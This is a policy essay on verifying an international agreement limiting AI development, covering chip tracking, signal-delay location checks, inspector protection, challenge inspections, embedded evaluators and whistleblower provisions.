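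Dividing a run among sites can also make it easier to discover. Some of the heaviest traffic, which would stay inside a single building, has to travel between sites, where it could be intercepted. More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and deliveries, and a mistake at any site could expose the project. If each of 100 sites independently had a 2 percent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that investigators would find at least one would be 87 percent (1 − 0.98^100). With a 0.1 percent chance per site, it would be less than 10 percent. Nobody has good estimates of these chances, and sensors alone would probably not provide them for sites of this size. The chances depend more on suppliers and employees, and on whether one discovery leads investigators to the other sites.

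Falling requirements make concealment easier without any such trade-off. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a dangerous capability every year, and better chips halve the power needed for a given amount of computation every two years, the power required falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. A project that needs a conspicuous 100-megawatt site today would need 10 megawatts in a little over two years, and 1 megawatt in about four and a half. The first rate is only an illustration, but even if both improvements came at half that speed, the project would reach Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit in less than five years.

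The parties could respond by lowering the agreement's threshold, but verifiers would then have to find sites they can't distinguish from hospitals. Astral Codex Ten expects that once anyone can train a dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between states that distrust each other will be possible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Slowing the improvement of chips and algorithms would postpone that point. Astral Codex Ten thinks stopping that improvement entirely could require authoritarian measures or a general slowdown of economic progress.

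## Tracking AI chips by identity and location

A site with 1,000 AI chips may look like a supermarket from above, but very few companies can make the chips inside. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward, with searches for secret buildings as a supplement.

One worry is that a state could divide a large training run among sites too small to stand out. Even if using 20 sites made the run 30 percent more expensive, a government could easily afford it.

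A search for data centers also turns up many buildings that are irrelevant to an AI agreement. In 2024, more than 80 percent of data centers' electricity went to computing other than AI, though AI's share has probably grown since then. Some data centers run classified government networks that no host would want to open to inspectors. An inspector inside a data center only needs to know about its AI chips.

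Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A registry could therefore list each chip at the factory, before anyone can hide it. Verifiers would then know how many chips to look for, whereas nobody knows how many hidden data centers there are.

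This works best for chips made after the agreement starts, and it works only if verifiers can trust the factories' production figures. China also makes AI chips, so the United States would need reliable figures from Chinese factories, and China would need them from American suppliers.

### Where the record can break

A chip passes through several companies during its life, and each transfer is a chance to lose track of it.

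| Stage | What the registry would record | How a chip could disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Number of working chips | The factory reports good chips as defective |
| Shipment | Sender, carrier and buyer | Someone steals the chip or falsifies the destination |
| Installation | Server and data center | The server maker sells to a front company |
| Resale | New owner and location | The seller doesn't report the sale |
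| Destruction | Identity of the scrapped chip | The owner writes off a working chip as broken |

Chip factories always discard part of their output, so inspectors would have to check the rejects as well as the finished chips. They would also need to see chips that break in use and are taken out of service.

The best-documented losses happen in the middle of the supply chain. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang believes this happens after Nvidia sells the chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies. Nvidia often doesn't know who the final users are because, in Huang's words, "they're not my customers."

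In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes what is apparently the same case as a conspiracy by three people to send China $2.5 billion of AI chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 83,000 chips, or fewer if the figure includes servers. If all 83,000 performed like H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about a year.

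Suspicions about where chips have gone can remain unresolved for years. In 2024, US Commerce Department investigators began examining whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was sending Nvidia chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports no public charges as of December 1, 2026. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But when House lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 hours this month, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold the company, according to a Republican summary cited in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia presumably has sales records with that number, but they can't show where a buyer later sent the chips.

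The best estimates of total losses measure different things. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents covers chips smuggled into China, while Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a million covers untraced chips worldwide. A smuggled chip may be running openly in a Chinese company's data center, and an untraced one may belong to a small business that has broken no law.

The distinction matters for a treaty because the Chinese government could find many of the smuggled chips if it wanted to. The United States could help by promising not to punish owners who declared them. American politicians would dislike such an amnesty, but without one the registry would start out missing many chips.

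### Serial numbers, tags and seals

Nuclear arms control has long involved tracking individual objects. Every long-range missile and heavy bomber covered by New START had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. The United States and Russia exchanged lists of these numbers and notified each other of changes. If inspectors found a missile that was not on the list, they had evidence of a violation without counting the whole arsenal.

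Identifiers would also stop an operator from moving the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. But a serial number is easy to copy. During the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a clear resin tag with reflective particles scattered through it. When lit from several angles, the particles produce a pattern that is extremely hard to reproduce, so an inspector can tell whether the tag is the original by comparing the pattern with earlier photographs.

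Seals show whether someone has opened a container. IAEA inspectors sometimes seal nuclear material with a loop of wire closed by a metal cap. The inside of the cap has random scratches, which the agency photographs beforehand and checks against the photograph when the seal comes back. Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-evident seals for AI chips too, but note that a seal can't prevent tampering.

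New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but the world has about 20 million advanced AI chips to track. Most of them sit under cooling equipment inside a server, so reading a physical tag on a chip means switching the server off and taking it apart. Inspectors could seal the whole server instead, but technicians have to replace failed chips, so even an honest operator would break seals regularly, and someone would have to record every repair.

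Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look for a random sample of the chips listed at each site, so they don't need to examine every chip. If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60). If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls to 45 percent, and inspectors need a sample of about 300 to get back to 95 percent.

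If an operator cheated by taking a few chips from each of many sites, inspectors who sampled 60 chips at each of ten of those sites would almost certainly find at least one missing. Determining why it was missing would be harder, because one missing chip could also be the result of theft or a clerical error, and an operator that wanted to cheat would have good reason to keep untidy records. The agreement would therefore need to specify how quickly an operator must account for a missing chip and how many unexplained losses would trigger a wider inspection.

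### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip can also carry an identifier that a computer can check remotely. The manufacturer stores a secret key, a long random number, inside the chip and gives verifiers a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm which chip signed them. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key.

To check the chip's location, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a new random number. This number is the challenge. The chip signs the challenge and returns it, and the landmark checks the signature and measures the round-trip time, *t*. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a chip whose signal moves at speed *v* can be no farther away than

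distance = *v* × *t* / 2.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometers of the landmark.

The operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the chip can't sign a random number before it arrives. A decoy computer beside the landmark wouldn't help, since without the key it would have to forward the number to the real chip and wait for the answer. A fast answer therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one reveals little, because fiber cables take detours, networks get busy, and every millisecond the chip spends on the signature adds 100 kilometers to the calculated limit.

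The 1,000-kilometer limit also applies only if the signal travels through ordinary fiber. Radio signals in air and laser signals between satellites move at nearly 300,000 kilometers a second. An operator with such a link could answer within 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 kilometers away, so a cautious verifier would calculate the limit using the higher speed.

Even then, the check can be useful over long distances. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometers from the southern Chinese island of Hainan, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The check is more difficult in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometers away. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in less than a millisecond to show that a chip there had not crossed the border, which leaves very little time for the signature.

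All of this depends on the key staying secret. An engineer who extracts it can put a copy in a small computer near the landmark, which will respond promptly while the real chip runs somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable governments, because the chips don't seem to have been tested extremely rigorously. They estimate that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop and test.

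A separate secure processor, sealed into a tamper-proof case with the chip, might be available sooner. Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another for production and installation, but inspectors would need physical access to every chip that received one. Both governments would also have to be confident that the other had not built in a secret way to extract the key.

A smuggler can also keep a chip from answering. The verifier then knows that the chip is unaccounted for, but not where it is, and chips that are broken or waiting in a warehouse don't answer either. Delay checks are therefore better at confirming that declared chips are in the right place than at finding hidden ones.

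### US legislation and Nvidia's tracking tool

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to do more to detect smuggling. A House member introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that a July 2025 version gave the Commerce Department several options. Exporters could arrange periodic audits at the buyer's site, have an American company certify that it still controlled the chips, use signal-delay checks with a trusted landmark, or use another method the department approved. An August 2025 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2025) was stricter in requiring a mechanism that "permits location verification" before export.

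The March 2026 version gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that periodic audits alone could satisfy this requirement, and that an operator who knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, wants random or short-notice inspections instead. The criticism is sound, and unique identifiers would not solve the problem, because an operator with enough warning could bring back the same chips it had lent out.

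The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the program's cost to the government at $12 million through 2031, assuming Congress provides the money.

As of early December 2026, the act is not law. Supporters want it in the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott signaled support for a group of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China.

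The chip industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account.

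Nvidia has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), the company's chief executive says that the tool helps detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company can stop it alone. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that its records feed into Commerce Department audits. Nvidia plans to make the tool compulsory for companies outside the United States that rent out its chips.

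A hundred thousand chips is about 0.5 percent of the world's advanced AI chips. The customers who have used the tool so far are also presumably those with the least to hide. The new requirement should make the tool more useful, because rental companies are among the intermediaries that US lawmakers suspect of helping Chinese customers get around export controls.

Neither the act nor Nvidia's tool would be enough for the reference agreement. The act covers American chips in foreign countries, so China would learn nothing from it about chips in the United States, and it would not cover the chips China makes for itself. A treaty would need a registry that both governments could check.

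### Objections to tracking

Governments may not want foreign officials or companies to track equipment on their territory. Huang told the Senate committee that some customers and countries might not accept Nvidia's tool. Scher and Thiergart argue that a delay check needs no on-site inspectors and may reveal only a chip's general location. American supporters of tracking say buyers would also benefit, because the US government could allow more exports to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia if it could confirm that the chips stayed there.

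That argument may persuade Malaysia, but China would gain little from it. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, one of the act's supporters praises it for "denying our adversaries access to computing power." China would hardly accept the same system, run from Washington, as neutral treaty verification. It would want to inspect the design, control some of the landmarks and apply the same checks to American chips.

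Supporters of the act say software could locate some chips already in use without new hardware. This may be good enough against ordinary smugglers, but a government with skilled engineers might alter the software or extract the keys. Scher and Thiergart expect that replacing a large share of the world's chips with secure new ones would take more than a year after production began. Until then, the parties to a treaty would have to monitor older chips through inspections and cameras, or add secure processors to them.

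Many buyers also fear that a tracking system would let a foreign government switch off their chips. A delay check doesn't require an off switch, since the chip only has to sign a number. But the fear is reasonable, because Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate advanced chips, and the system would verify that license before a chip could connect. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action taken through verification technology. In the reference agreement, that could mean neither Washington nor Beijing could disable a chip alone. This would prevent one country from abusing the switch, but it would also let a violator veto its own punishment, so it might be better to leave the switch out of a treaty.

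Tracking could also reveal a lot about customers. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, says signal-delay checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That claim is plausible if the checks show only a chip's country, which is mostly what export controls require.

The reference agreement would require a record of which building each chip is in and who operates it. A rival government with the complete registry could see where a country's AI computing capacity is and how fast each company is expanding, and could use the registry as a list of targets in wartime. Each country could instead keep the full registry at home and disclose only the entries that inspectors selected. It would first have to give the other side a digital fingerprint of the whole file, so that any later change to the entries could be detected.

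## Treaty inspectors who can be recognized and followed

If each country keeps its chip registry at home, foreign inspectors still have to visit data centers and compare the entries with the machines. Eventually they will also want to see an undeclared building. The host government will probably know who the inspectors are before they arrive, because host governments have normally received inspectors' names under arms control treaties.

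### Names, objections and immunities

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* required the treaty's secretariat to send every member the names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience of its proposed inspectors within 30 days of the convention taking effect. Members then had 30 days to answer in writing. A member can refuse an inspector, who then takes no part in inspections there. But once the secretariat has announced an inspection, the member can't remove an inspector it has already accepted, so it can't stall the inspection by objecting to someone on the team.

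Nuclear inspections follow a similar procedure. Under an agreement published in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), the head of the IAEA gives the government each proposed inspector's name in writing. If a state objects to an inspector under such an agreement, the agency proposes a substitute. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the agency's Board of Governors can take up the matter.

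Inspectors also receive legal protection. The IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities, which the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975) reprints, gives experts on missions for the agency, including inspectors, the protection their work requires. The host may not arrest them, seize their baggage or read their official papers. In return, the agency has to help national authorities prevent abuses of these privileges. Chemical weapons inspectors have protections close to those of diplomats, and visas valid for at least two years, so a host can't block a visit by delaying a visa.

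None of these rules forbids the host from watching inspectors. Face recognition makes them easier to follow, though it doesn't tell the host who they are, because the host already has their names and passport photographs. Following them can do harm in four ways. An inspector's travel may reveal the target of an inspection. People other than the host may threaten inspectors, or someone may retaliate against them after the job is over. The host may find out who has been talking to them. It may also learn things about their past that convince it, rightly or wrongly, that they are spies.

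### How much surprise is left to lose

Treaty rules can also make inspections less of a surprise. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least 48 hours' notice before inspectors reach a plant that works with Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some civilian uses but could also help to make weapons. East Germany accepted unannounced nuclear inspections, but the IAEA was to tell it, whenever practicable, roughly when to expect them.

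Tracking inspectors matters only if it gives the host more warning than the treaty does. Suppose an AI agreement requires 24 hours' notice. If the host learns from a hotel booking three days ahead that a chip specialist is heading for a certain province, it has 72 hours instead.

What it can do with the extra time depends on the size of the site. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 10,000 chips weigh more than 160 tonnes, not counting racks and cooling equipment. Trucks could carry the servers away in three days, but the substation and chillers would stay behind. The servers for 100 chips would fit in a single truck. At either site, an operator can stop a training run and delete its records in minutes. A day's notice is therefore tolerable if inspectors only need to establish that a large data center exists, but much worse if they need to know what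 the chips were doing.

Surprise inspections can expose hidden equipment, as one did in Iraq in June 1991. IAEA inspectors arrived unannounced at a military site near Fallujah, and guards held them at the gate. Inspectors who had climbed a water tower saw trucks leaving by another exit. Their colleagues drove after the trucks and photographed uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspection succeeded because the equipment was bulky and inspectors were watching the back of the site.

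Iraq worked hard to prevent more surprises of this kind. Its officials accompanied the UN teams, and inspectors assumed that Iraqi intelligence had bugged their hotel rooms and offices, so they avoided discussing targets there.

Decoy visits can make tracking inspectors less useful. Suppose inspectors visit a province once a month to check its declared data centers, but one of the 12 trips each year is really for a hidden site. A host that sees the team arrive knows only that there is an 8 percent chance it is coming for the hidden site. If stopping the secret run and clearing away the evidence takes three days, the project loses 36 days a year by doing so for every trip. The 11 routine visits are necessary anyway, so using them as cover adds no expense.

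This works only if the trips look alike, with the same specialists and equipment, and if the team chooses its destination as late as possible. It works poorly in a province with no declared data centers, because inspectors have no ordinary reason to go there. That gives a government a reason to hide a data center in such a province. Random visits to these provinces would help, though the host government might reasonably ask why inspectors were going there.

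A large rotating pool of inspectors offers limited protection. The host has every inspector's photograph and can search 500 faces as easily as 50, so it can still recognize them all. The main benefit is that a single arrival reveals less about the purpose of the trip. If only five people in the pool can examine a Chinese AI chip, the host can guess why one of them has come, but it learns little if 200 people can do that work.

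Finding 200 inspectors would be difficult. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors. By the agency's account, they made up about a third of the core group it relied on there. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, condemned the decision but acknowledged that Iran's agreement formally permitted it. An AI treaty would draw on a small field too, and the best-qualified people would mostly have worked for the companies under inspection or for their competitors.

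### Danger from others, and after the mission

Most attacks on inspectors have been aimed at a convoy rather than at particular people in it. Snipers fired on UN chemical weapons inspectors near Damascus in August 2013. In May 2014, attackers in Syria used a roadside bomb and gunfire against a convoy from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which conducts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In December 2024, a drone hit an IAEA vehicle on the road to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Better face recognition would have made little difference in any of these cases, because what the attackers needed to know was the route.

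Identification matters more when inspectors can be threatened at home. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the Iranian newspaper *Kayhan* called for IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi to be executed as an Israeli spy. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations denied that Iran was threatening Grossi or the inspectors. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran in early July. Austria later assigned a special police unit to guard Grossi in Vienna. The *Wall Street Journal* linked this to a threat from Iran, but the IAEA would not confirm where the threat came from.

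Grossi is a public figure, and anyone could have found him without software, but ordinary inspectors have relied partly on being obscure. Someone who photographs a team at a hotel can now run the faces through a search website and may find an inspector's old university page, and through it the inspector's family. Inspectors also generally lose their protection from arrest after a mission, though they keep immunity for official acts, so a former inspector who returns as a tourist takes a risk that treaty organizations can't do much about.

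The Chemical Weapons Convention sends its list of inspectors to more than 190 member governments, while the reference AI agreement would send its list to only two. The joint secretariat could also keep inspectors' names and photographs out of its publications. The host could still identify them from the list, but it would be harder for everyone else.

Another remedy is to send fewer people. The IAEA has long used cameras to watch nuclear material between visits, and has tested small floating robots that photograph spent fuel in storage ponds. Cameras avoid the risk that someone will follow an inspector or threaten the inspector's family, but they work only as long as the host country leaves them alone. Iran stopped giving the agency its camera recordings in February 2021 and removed 27 cameras in June 2022. The agency could see that the cameras were gone, which is useful evidence, but could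 not reconstruct what Iran had made in the meantime.

Robots would face the same problem, and a host that worries about what an inspector might notice will worry more about a machine that records everything it passes. The host might insist on driving the robot itself, which would also let it choose where the robot looked. Remote inspection seems best suited to declared data centers, where the parties can agree in advance on the equipment and its position. It would be of little use at a suspected site that the host denies exists.

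### Who has been talking to the inspectors

In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. According to the Dutch defense ministry, which made the case public that October, the men had parked a rental car next to the building with an antenna and other equipment in the trunk for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England and on a suspected chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. The Dutch said the four also planned to travel to Spiez in Switzerland, where a laboratory tests samples for the OPCW. The Netherlands put them on a plane to Moscow. Russia denied that they had been on a hacking mission.

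The operation failed, and nobody has shown that it harmed an inspector. Russia belongs to the OPCW and already had the inspectors' names, but the organization's network could have held information that membership did not provide, such as draft findings, travel plans and correspondence with witnesses. If a treaty body protects its inspectors in the field but runs a weak network at headquarters, a single breach can expose all of this.

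Inside the host country, inspectors seldom meet anyone alone. A manual from NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, quotes a law requiring an enforcement officer to accompany the inspectors, observe all their verification activities and clear up any ambiguities. Escorts have legitimate uses. They give inspectors access, prevent accidents and can testify that an inspector did nothing improper. But they also make it very hard for a technician to tell an inspector anything the management would dislike.

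The UN Security Council tried to get around this in Iraq in 2002 by giving inspectors the right to interview people in private. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, reported in January 2003 that most of the Iraqis his team asked would speak only with an Iraqi official present or a tape recorder running. They may have been under orders or afraid. Either way, a private interview gave little protection to someone who still had to live under a government that knew about it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, which would again put a government official in the interview.

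Phone records extend the problem to evenings and weekends. Suppose a host has location data for a million people in a city, 300 of whom work on a secret AI project. An inspector goes out to dinner, and about 200 of the million phones are close by. If those phones are a random sample, the chance that at least one belongs to the project is about 6 percent:

1 − (1 − 300/1,000,000)^200 ≈ 0.06.

So a single match is unusual enough to investigate. But if the inspectors eat out a hundred times, about six dinners will produce a match by chance, and some engineer who only went out to eat will come under suspicion. A real informant who meets an inspector twice is in much greater danger, because two matches are harder to explain as coincidence.

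A treaty ban on tracking inspectors would be hard to enforce, because cameras and phone networks record everyone and a government can search those records without leaving a trace outside its own computers. Bans on actions that inspectors can notice would be easier to enforce. In 2019 Iran briefly prevented an IAEA inspector from leaving the country after alleging that a test at the Natanz enrichment plant had detected explosives on her. The agency rejected the allegation, and the case was before its board within days. A treaty could also ban searching inspectors' devices, approaching their families and questioning people they have met. These bans would limit what a host could openly do with the results of surveillance, though they wouldn't stop the surveillance itself.

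### Checking that an inspector is an inspector

Host governments can also use identification legitimately, to check whether an inspector works for an intelligence agency, as some did when the CIA penetrated the UN teams in Iraq. A host can look for gaps in an inspector's career, search old photographs for the same face under another name, or check whether a supposed engineer has published any engineering work. A host that can do this well may be more willing to admit inspectors.

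As in any search for rare targets, screening inspectors for spies can flag more honest people than spies, but here the host hardly suffers from the mistakes. Suppose five of 500 proposed inspectors work for an intelligence service. Screening catches four of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 495, which is about ten people. If the host refuses all 14, it keeps out most of the spies, while the treaty organization loses ten honest inspectors, whose reputations may also suffer. A host that wants to weaken inspections can also refuse its most capable critics and call that screening. An AI treaty should therefore cap refusals, or at least require the host to accept a replacement with the same skills before a refusal takes effect.

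Even good screening of inspectors does not guarantee that the information they collect stays confidential. Iran has known its inspectors' names for decades and could reject any of them, but its complaints have long been about leaks. In 2012, after a series of assassinations of Iranian nuclear scientists, Iranian officials suggested that the killers might have used information from IAEA interviews. They offered no public proof, but the suspicion alone may have made frightened scientists unwilling to talk to inspectors.

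The wars of 2025 and 2026 made this much worse. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during talks about its nuclear program, and AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* reports that nuclear sites were bombed repeatedly in both conflicts. In August, Iran's atomic energy chief ruled out inspections of the damaged sites until a protocol for wartime conditions was approved, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. In November, Iran refused even to discuss resuming inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran said it would return to its obligations when conditions allowed. The IAEA called its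 lack of information a proliferation concern and encouraged gradual steps. Its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but not the sites bombed in June 2025.

Iran also protested to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the IAEA's work must stay confidential. With that much money on offer, a security service will regard any private conversation with a foreigner as a possible sale of information. Iran's ambassador Reza Najafi argued that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The argument is convenient for a government with near weapons-grade uranium that nobody can account for, but it is not absurd. China could make the same argument about data centers, because their exact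 locations and cooling systems would be useful to an air force choosing targets. Background checks on inspectors cannot remove this concern, because even an honest inspector's report may help someone plan an attack.

### Twenty challenge inspections a year

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules for surprise visits of any proposed AI treaty. Scher and colleagues say they modeled these rules on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the two differ in important ways.

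| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours | Needs a consensus of the Executive Council |
| Access | Up to 108 hours after the team enters the country | Within 24 hours of the council's call |
| Watching the exits | Begins within 12 hours of the team's arrival | Allowed from the council's call until access |
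| Inspectors | From a list that the host has accepted | Approved by both the host and the accuser |
| Annual limit | None | 20 in each party's territory |

The draft is much faster once the council has acted. Twenty visits would probably be enough if satellite and electricity data had already narrowed the candidates to a few dozen buildings.

The consensus rule undoes most of this. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and Article X makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either country could veto an inspection of its own sites. Even a member that intended to agree would learn the address during the council's discussion, before the 24 hours began, and would not need to follow the inspectors to find out where they were going.

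The chemical convention's rule is better because an inspection goes ahead if the council does nothing. In a council of two countries, the equivalent rule would let each demand up to 20 inspections a year without the other's consent. The quota would protect the host from harassment, which is presumably the purpose of the consensus rule.

Fallujah showed that watching the exits is useful, but someone has to be there to do it. If the suspected site is 2,000 kilometers from the nearest embassy, most of the 24 hours may pass before the first official arrives. Satellites or inspectors who already live in the region could watch the site for part of that time.

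Article X also contains two secrecy rules that are hard to reconcile. Inspectors must take "absolute care" with the host's sensitive information and pass on only what concerns the agreement. But the treaty's technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, to support their own intelligence work. The first rule could satisfy a host only if the inspectors filter their notes before the notes leave the site. In that case, the host has good reason to study who the inspectors are.

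### Inspectors who stay

Inspectors who live beside a site do not have to make a trip that could warn the host of an inspection. The INF Treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors at each of its two monitored missile plants, and everybody knew who they were. The host could watch them for years, learn their habits and perhaps try to recruit them. But the inspectors checked what left the plant every day, so they did not need surprise.

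This arrangement suits declared data centers, where a large training run lasts for weeks or months. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for research, with American and Chinese auditors working inside selected high-risk organizations. Resident inspectors can't search for hidden sites, though they might reach one sooner than a team flying in from abroad.

The American AI developer Anthropic now has a voluntary version of such inspections. In October 2026 it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, workspace and equipment in its offices. They can use internal tools with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company compares them to resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside large banks.

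Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants the public to be able to hold it to account, but some of the evidence could help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators therefore see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Treaty negotiators would recognize this reason for using inspectors. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, much as a treaty party would ask whether an inspector works for a rival's intelligence service.

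The rules on publication are the most useful part for a treaty. Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and EconoTimes notes that Anthropic itself decides what falls into them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a broader right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers.

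In return, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know roughly how much of the argument depends on it. Treaty inspectors should have the same rights. Readers could then distinguish a report that found no violation but had to leave out most of its evidence from one that left out only a floor plan.

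The comparison has limits. Anthropic invited METR, can presumably end the arrangement, and supplies the equipment METR's staff use, so it may be able to see what they open. Nobody has suggested that the six are in danger or that they work for a foreign power. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that a credible evaluation requires the right expertise and methods that others can repeat, as well as access. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay for them and how they would stay independent.

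## Insiders who report violations

Inspectors, whether visiting or resident, depend on the host for access. The engineers, electricians and accountants on a secret project already have access, and a treaty can try to make it safe for any of them to report it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research. Eight concern covert projects, and whistleblowers rank first among those eight.

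Large AI projects need many people, who could report violations. Baker and colleagues found that developers named 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers. Reporting also needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and staff interviews could both be ready within a year.

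Informants are even more important for verifying limits on research. Scher cites a finding that developers had worked out about half of the new algorithms in two leading models using fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Satellites will not find a machine that small. A colleague might know about it, but such a small project may have very few people who could report it.

Who knows about a violation depends on what kind it is. An undeclared data center involves builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip and power suppliers, and the staff who handle contracts and payments. A secret training run inside a declared data center involves fewer people, mainly the AI engineers, the managers of the computing cluster, the officials who ordered the run and whoever deceives the monitoring equipment. Informants should therefore be better at exposing undeclared data centers than secret training runs. But an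 electrician may know only that a warehouse has a surprisingly large power supply, and has no reason to report this unless they also know that the owner declared the building as a warehouse.

### What an insider could report, and to whom

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects anyone who in good faith provides credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Its examples include concealed chips, undeclared data centers, banned research and false declarations. Employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials qualify, as do family members and close associates who help the informant or are in danger because of the report. Informants can report to the treaty's technical body, a connected national channel or any member government, and they can stay anonymous.

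Member states may not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison informants, and a confidentiality agreement can't stop them from reporting. Members must offer informants and their families asylum, travel documents and help with a safe journey. Revealing an informant's identity without authorization violates the treaty. According to Scher and colleagues, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's inspection system protects informants from their own governments.

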